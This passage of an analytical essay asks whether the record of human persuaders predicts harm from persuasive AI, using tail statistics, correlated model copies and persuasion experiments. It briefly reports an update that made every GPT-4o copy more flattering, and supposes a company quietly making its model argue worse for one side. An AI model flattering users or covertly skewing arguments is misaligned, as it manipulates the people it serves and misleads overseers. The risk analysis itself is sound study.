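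Comparisons with a few famous cases also tend to get more credit than they deserve. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected to how people use "outside view", a term that originally meant predicting an event from how often similar events had happened. He estimated that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. In the rest, people were extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts or reacting to how strange a claim sounded. He suggests reserving "reference class" for large sets of closely similar cases and calling looser comparisons analogies.

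By that standard, thousands of canvassers' conversations are a reference class for how an AI will do in one conversation, but a dozen dictators and cult leaders are only an analogy for how much harm an AI could do. How much weight that analogy deserves depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that the same causes are at work.

### Three ways a new case can differ from old ones

Statisticians face a similar choice when they apply old data to a new population. The new population may contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, a change they call covariate shift. Suppose a party's past campaigns reached 90% of voters by leaflet and 10% in conversation, and that a leaflet moved voters by 1 point and a conversation by 4. The average effect was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 points. If the next campaign reverses the proportions, the party can expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7 points.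 It has never run such a campaign, but it has data on both kinds of contact and only needs to weight them differently.

A lack of overlap means that the old data contains no cases like the new ones. If no voter ever had more than one conversation with the party, its records can't show what effect twenty would have. The party has to assume a pattern, such as each extra conversation adding half as much as the one before.

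The mechanism may also change, so the same contact has a different effect. If voters hang up on machines, the 4-point estimate from human conversations is wrong for an AI caller, and more data on human conversations won't correct it.

The four limits on a human persuader don't all fall into the same group:

| Limit | How AI compares with the human record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finite hours | Beyond the human range, with apparently the same causes | AI makes far more claims in a typed conversation, and claims seem to work the same way for both |
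| One conversation at a time | Within the range of large organisations at first, then beyond it | A party could find 7,000 talkers, but nobody has held a personal conversation with every member of a nation |
| Dependence on lieutenants | Different causes | Copies don't compete or defect as people do, and they tend to share the same faults |
| Death | Within the human range so far | Churches have outlasted their founders by centuries, while GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT |

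The evidence that the causes of persuasion stay the same is strongest for throughput. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness about equally well among the human groups (R² = 0.89) and among the versions of AI (R² = 0.90), when each was analyzed separately. AI seems to have followed the same pattern as the humans, but with more claims and more persuasion. Its lead did not come from sounding more certain, since it used fewer words such as "absolutely" than the humans did, and adjusting for this kind of language did not reduce the lead.

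*Just the Facts* also suggests that information accounts for most of the AI's effect. An AI told to argue against conspiracy theories without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did far worse than every other version. One that supplied relevant facts without being told to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI, so their comparison can't detect a cause of persuasion that depends on people knowing that they are.

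It is less clear whether concurrency changes only the scale of persuasion or also its causes. Each of a million simultaneous conversations may work just as it would have alone. But people usually try out a new opinion on their friends, and if the friends have been talking to the same AI, they may no longer talk anyone out of it. AI would then have changed one of the causes too, and experiments that recruit strangers one at a time would miss it.

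### Multiplying the scale

Suppose AI leaves the causes alone and makes each harmful persuader's efforts bigger. In many kinds of disaster, the chance of harm above some level x falls roughly as

**x^(−a)**

Here a sets how quickly extreme cases become rare. If a = 1, harm ten times as great is ten times as rare, and if a = 2, it is a hundred times as rare. If AI multiplies every persuader's harm by k, anyone who would once have caused harm of x/k now causes x. The chance of exceeding x therefore becomes

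**(x / k)^(−a) = k^a × x^(−a)**

Suppose that a = 1 and k = 10, and that one persuader in 10,000 used to harm more than 1,000 people and one in 10 million more than a million. Those odds are now one in 1,000 and one in a million. Every extreme outcome is ten times as likely, so anyone who knew a and k could work out the new odds from the old record.

If a is 0.5, the same tenfold increase in scale multiplies the chance by 3.2, and if a is 2, by 100. Ten times as many persuaders would produce ten times as many extreme cases on average, whatever a is. So if a is below 1, tools that let more people try would matter more than tools that make each attempt bigger.

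Nobody seems to have measured the tail exponent *a* for persuaders. The nearest estimate is for wars, which some of the worst persuaders started. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) studied 565 conflicts since AD 1 with more than 3,000 casualties each, including the violence of Stalin's and Mao's regimes against their own citizens. It estimated *a* at between 0.63 and 0.67. At those values, a tenfold increase in scale would make each extreme outcome between four and five times as likely.

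However, k has to measure harm. An AI might hold a million times as many conversations as a person but get only twice as many people to listen, in which case k would be closer to 2 than to a million.

### A ceiling in the record

The calculation also fails if human limits capped past harm. If leaders had to know all their devoted followers, and so could never manage more than 1,000, the record couldn't show how many people would have followed a leader without that limit.

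Statisticians can test for a ceiling. *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions* (2015) proposes a formal test of whether a natural limit, such as the maximum possible loss on an insurance contract, has cut off the extreme end of some data. As a simplified example, suppose ten leaders each had more than 100 devoted followers, and a = 1. Without a ceiling, each would have a 5 in 6 chance of having more than 120. The chance that none did would be about 1 in 60 million ((1/6)^10), so luck would be a poor explanation for that result. But all ten would stay below 1,000 by luck 35% of the time (0.9^10), so ten cases could not reveal a ceiling there.

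A ceiling therefore shows up in the data only when many cases fall close to it. *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (2016) also estimates what the extremes would have looked like with no ceiling. In principle, this method could use a record of human persuaders to make a forecast for AI, provided the distribution above the ceiling continues the pattern below it. This forecast would require a long list of harmful persuaders with their methods and numbers of victims, which nobody seems to have compiled.

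Even without such a list, it's clear that no single ceiling covers all persuaders. In 1978, more than 900 people died at Jonestown, an American sect's settlement in Guyana, while about 73 million died in the Second World War. Sect leaders depend heavily on personal contact with their followers, whereas Hitler had an army and a state. So there may be a fairly low ceiling on harm through personal relationships and a much higher one on harm through governments. If so, AI could raise the first a great deal but would affect the second less.

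Wars have a ceiling that nobody disputes, because a war can't kill more people than are alive. It matters because when a is below 1, extreme cases are so large that they outweigh their rarity, and without a ceiling the average war would have infinitely many deaths. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale. If y is a war's death toll adjusted to today's population, H is the number of people alive (7.2 billion in 2015) and L is the smallest toll they counted, the stretched toll is

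**z = L − H × ln((H − y) / (H − L))**

The Second World War's death toll, scaled to the 2015 population, is about 228 million, and the formula raises it only to 231 million. The formula would raise the toll of a war that killed half of humanity from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and the toll of a war that killed everyone to infinity. Because the converted numbers have no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb could fit a standard curve for unlimited extremes and then convert the results back.

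For wars above 145,000 deaths on the adjusted scale, the estimated true average was 36.9 million deaths, compared with 17.7 million in the record. The worst possible wars are so rare that most samples contain too few of them. A record of past persuaders might understate the danger in the same way, even if AI changed nothing.

But the method worked because Cirillo and Taleb knew the ceiling beforehand and had hundreds of cases, none of which had come near it. The deadliest conflict, in third-century China, killed 19% of the world's population. The exact value of the ceiling, H, made little difference, since raising it to 9 billion raised the average only to 40.4 million. For persuaders, we don't know the ceiling, we have few extreme cases, and the dispute is about whether the worst of them had already reached it.

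The war data have a milder version of this problem. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war involving the Romans could hardly have spread to the Americas, while a modern war could reach everyone. They still applied today's ceiling to ancient wars, which is a bit like assuming that Rasputin could have spoken to a whole country.

Their data also show that a quiet period proves little. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52% (e^(−60/93)). Catastrophes caused by persuaders may be about as rare, and chatbots have been in wide use only since late 2022.

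### Copies that fail or succeed together

An organisation with many speakers usually gets fairly predictable results, because good and bad performances cancel out. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) in how well individual persuaders do, N the number of persuaders, and r the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0, one persuader's success has nothing to do with another's, and if r is 1, they all do equally well or badly. The average result then has a variance of

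**s² × (1 + (N − 1) × r) / N**

The square root of this is the spread of the average. For 10,000 persuaders it comes to:

| Correlation between persuaders (r) | Spread of their average result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 s |
| 0.01 | 0.10 s |
| 0.1 | 0.32 s |
| 0.7 | 0.84 s |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the average ten times as variable as it would be with independent persuaders. Adding more persuaders barely reduces the spread. With a correlation of 0.1, it falls only from 0.33 s with 100 persuaders to 0.32 s with 10,000.

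If results follow a bell curve, the average of 10,000 independent persuaders will practically never beat expectations by half the standard deviation of a single persuader's results. If the persuaders' results have a correlation of 0.1, the average beats expectations by that much about 6% of the time and falls that far short about as often. Correlation doesn't raise the expected average, so it makes AI more dangerous mainly where harm depends on crossing a threshold, such as winning over enough soldiers for a coup. In those cases, an unusually successful effort does much more damage than an unusually unsuccessful one prevents.

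Copies of an AI model are likely to behave alike because they have the same training and usually the same instructions. The GPT-4o update, for example, made every copy more flattering at once. If one copy has found an argument that works on lonely people, the others can make it too, but one filter or one newspaper story may also stop all of them.

There is some evidence on how strong the correlation might be. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Meta model bet on the answers to quiz questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between their errors was 0.70. To show what this means, the researchers calculated how many independent forecasters would be worth as much as N correlated ones:

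**effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)**

Ten copies of a model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and increasing the number to forty made no difference. Part of the cause seems to be the training stage in which a model learns to give the kind of answer people prefer. In one larger model, that stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. In another test, giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

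Models from different companies aren't independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of companies may overstate how different their models are. Shared errors could make one company's model less reliable at catching another's manipulation.

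None of these studies measured persuasion. A model's success on a quiz question depends only on the model and the question, but its success in a conversation also depends on the listener, and listeners differ a lot. The correlation between conversations should therefore be much lower than 0.7, though the table shows that even a low correlation matters. Human lieutenants' results are correlated too. All of Reinhardt's students learned from the same model speeches, so a weak argument in his material would have failed in hundreds of village halls. But the students could replace it with one of their own, and their rivals in the party were writing different material.

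### One persuader or a million?

To apply the human record to AI, we also have to decide what to count. Suppose one human persuader in a million causes a catastrophe. (This figure is invented, and the true rate depends on who counts as a persuader.) What would that rate imply for an AI model with a million copies?

| How the copies behave | Chance of at least one catastrophic copy | Number of catastrophic copies if it happens |
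|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Usually one or two |
| In 1,000 groups of 1,000 identical copies | 0.1% | Usually 1,000 |
| All identically | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

In every row, the expected number of catastrophic copies is one. If the copies are independent, we should probably expect one or two disasters of a size that has occurred before, whereas if they are identical, there will almost certainly be no disaster, but one that did happen would have no historical equivalent.

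Treating each copy as one human persuader may be a mistake, because the humans in the record had whole careers, while a copy may have only one short conversation. At 343,000 conversations per working life, a million conversations amount to about three careers. Counted that way, the chance of a catastrophe is about three in a million.

Whether we should count models, conversations or crises depends on what makes a persuader catastrophic. If it takes rare talent or malice, all copies of a model share it or none do, so we should count models. If it takes a chance meeting with the right listener, every conversation is a separate attempt, so we should count conversations. If it takes a national crisis, we should count crises, because a country that has just lost a war has one crisis no matter how many copies are running. The answer probably varies with the kind of harmful persuader. A fraudster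 needs the right listener far more than a crisis, so counting conversations makes much more sense for fraud than for revolutions.

Correlation between attempts also affects the tests that developers run. One proposed standard for an inability argument was 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. If attempts are independent, this takes about 4,600 failures in a row (0.999^4,603 ≈ 1%). But if the model keeps trying similar approaches on similar testers, the developer may learn little more than that those approaches don't work on those people. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts, the effective number of attempts can't exceed 10, however many the developer runs. The formula behind that limit describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to rare successes, but it suggests that 500 varied attempts could be more informative than 5,000 similar ones.

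### The case for a mere shift in the odds

A government with a national radio network could already reach nearly everyone, and the radio studies found the most harm where the state and many listeners were already hostile to the victims. AI would still be something new if its ability to converse made it much more persuasive, but Argyle et al. (2025) found no sign of this. All four types of persuasive AI they tested changed people's attitudes and their support for candidates. However, neither tailoring the message nor letting people interact with the AI worked much better than a single generic message. If that's right, the long record of leaflets is a rough guide to what persuasive chatbots can do.

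The larger British experiments found conversation up to 52% more persuasive than a short message. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them. A popular broadcaster can have a thousand times the audience of an obscure one, but no experiment has found one persuader to be a thousand times as convincing as another.

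The great demagogues also seem to have owed much of their success to circumstances. World-class debaters were only a few points more persuasive than random crowd workers, and the Nazi vote rose about as fast where Hitler never spoke as where he did. If millions of Germans in 1932 wanted someone who would get rid of the established parties, another agitator might have taken Hitler's place. A country in crisis seldom lacks agitators, so a million artificial ones might only compete with the humans for the same followers.

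This part of the argument applies better to a leader's rise than to what the leader does in power. Jones and Olken found that the deaths of autocrats changed their countries' economic growth, so it matters who takes power. Another agitator might have won as many votes as Hitler without starting a war.

Audiences also still limit how fast persuasion can happen, since AI adds no hours to anyone's day. Kalla's field experiment and the midterm texting campaigns support this for politics, where people don't much want to talk. On this view, human limits weren't holding the worst persuaders back, k is modest, and we can still use the historical record if we correct for scale. The best evidence against this view would be a field study in which people chose to spend long hours with a persuasive AI and changed something important in their lives as a result.

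### The case for a break with the record

Nobody has ever answered a whole nation's objections one person at a time, so we can't tell from the historical record what would happen. Leaflets and speeches work best on people who already half agree. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. If a persuader can turn opponents into supporters, it doesn't have to wait for a crisis to do so. But some of those opponents were presumably close to the middle of the scale, where a small shift was enough to make them supporters, and most of the effect on opinions had faded within ten months.

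Private conversation also removes a check on lying. Journalists and opponents can correct a false claim in a speech, but only the listener can correct one in a private chat. Listeners in these experiments were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

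Giving both sides the same technology might not restore the old balance either. Rival parties used to have their own speakers. If they all rent the same company's model, the company can influence the contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. It could also make the model argue slightly worse for one side without telling anyone.

A different argument for a break is that one system could combine the skills of many persuaders. Even the most gifted human leaves most people cold. Someone who adored Father Coughlin might have laughed at Rasputin. But perhaps nearly everyone would fall for somebody, and an AI that could imitate every style could be that somebody for each listener. If each of m persuaders works on a share q of the population, and being open to one has nothing to do with being open to another, then the share open to at least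 one of them is

**1 − (1 − q)^m**

If fifty persuaders can each persuade 5% of people, and their chances of success are independent, about 92% of people would be persuaded by at least one of them. No single human, or broadcaster with one voice, could reach that share.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence. If the same gullible 5% fall for all fifty persuaders, combining them adds nothing. The existing evidence slightly favours this kind of overlap. Personalisation added 0.4 points in the British experiments, and conversations that relied on stories or careful listening did no better than factual ones. If people differed greatly in which style persuades them, matching the style to the person should have helped more. But these were short conversations about public policy, and no persuader asked anyone to give up their family or life savings.

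There are practical obstacles too. Part of Coughlin's appeal was that he was a priest, and software can't imitate that for listeners who know it is software. The AI would have to find out which style suits each listener, and each wrong guess would use up some of that person's patience. Developers would have trouble training it because nobody can quickly measure whether a conversation has changed someone's life. Developers can measure whether people come back, buy something or donate, and a system trained on those measures could learn a good deal about persuasion.

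Using AI systems as the reference class has its own problem, because evidence about current models may soon be a poor guide to the newest ones. Earlier chatbots were only as persuasive as campaign videos, but the seven newer ones that Chen and colleagues tested were more persuasive than the videos. Among those seven, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

Researchers could test the argument about combined skills fairly directly by having the same people discuss one subject with several very different persuaders, in random order. If people who resist one persuader nearly always resist the others, a system that can imitate them all gains little. If most people are persuaded by at least one, the formula's 92% would look more plausible. An ethics committee might approve this experiment for housing policy, but it would be very unlikely to approve it for the cases that matter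 most, such as joining a violent sect.
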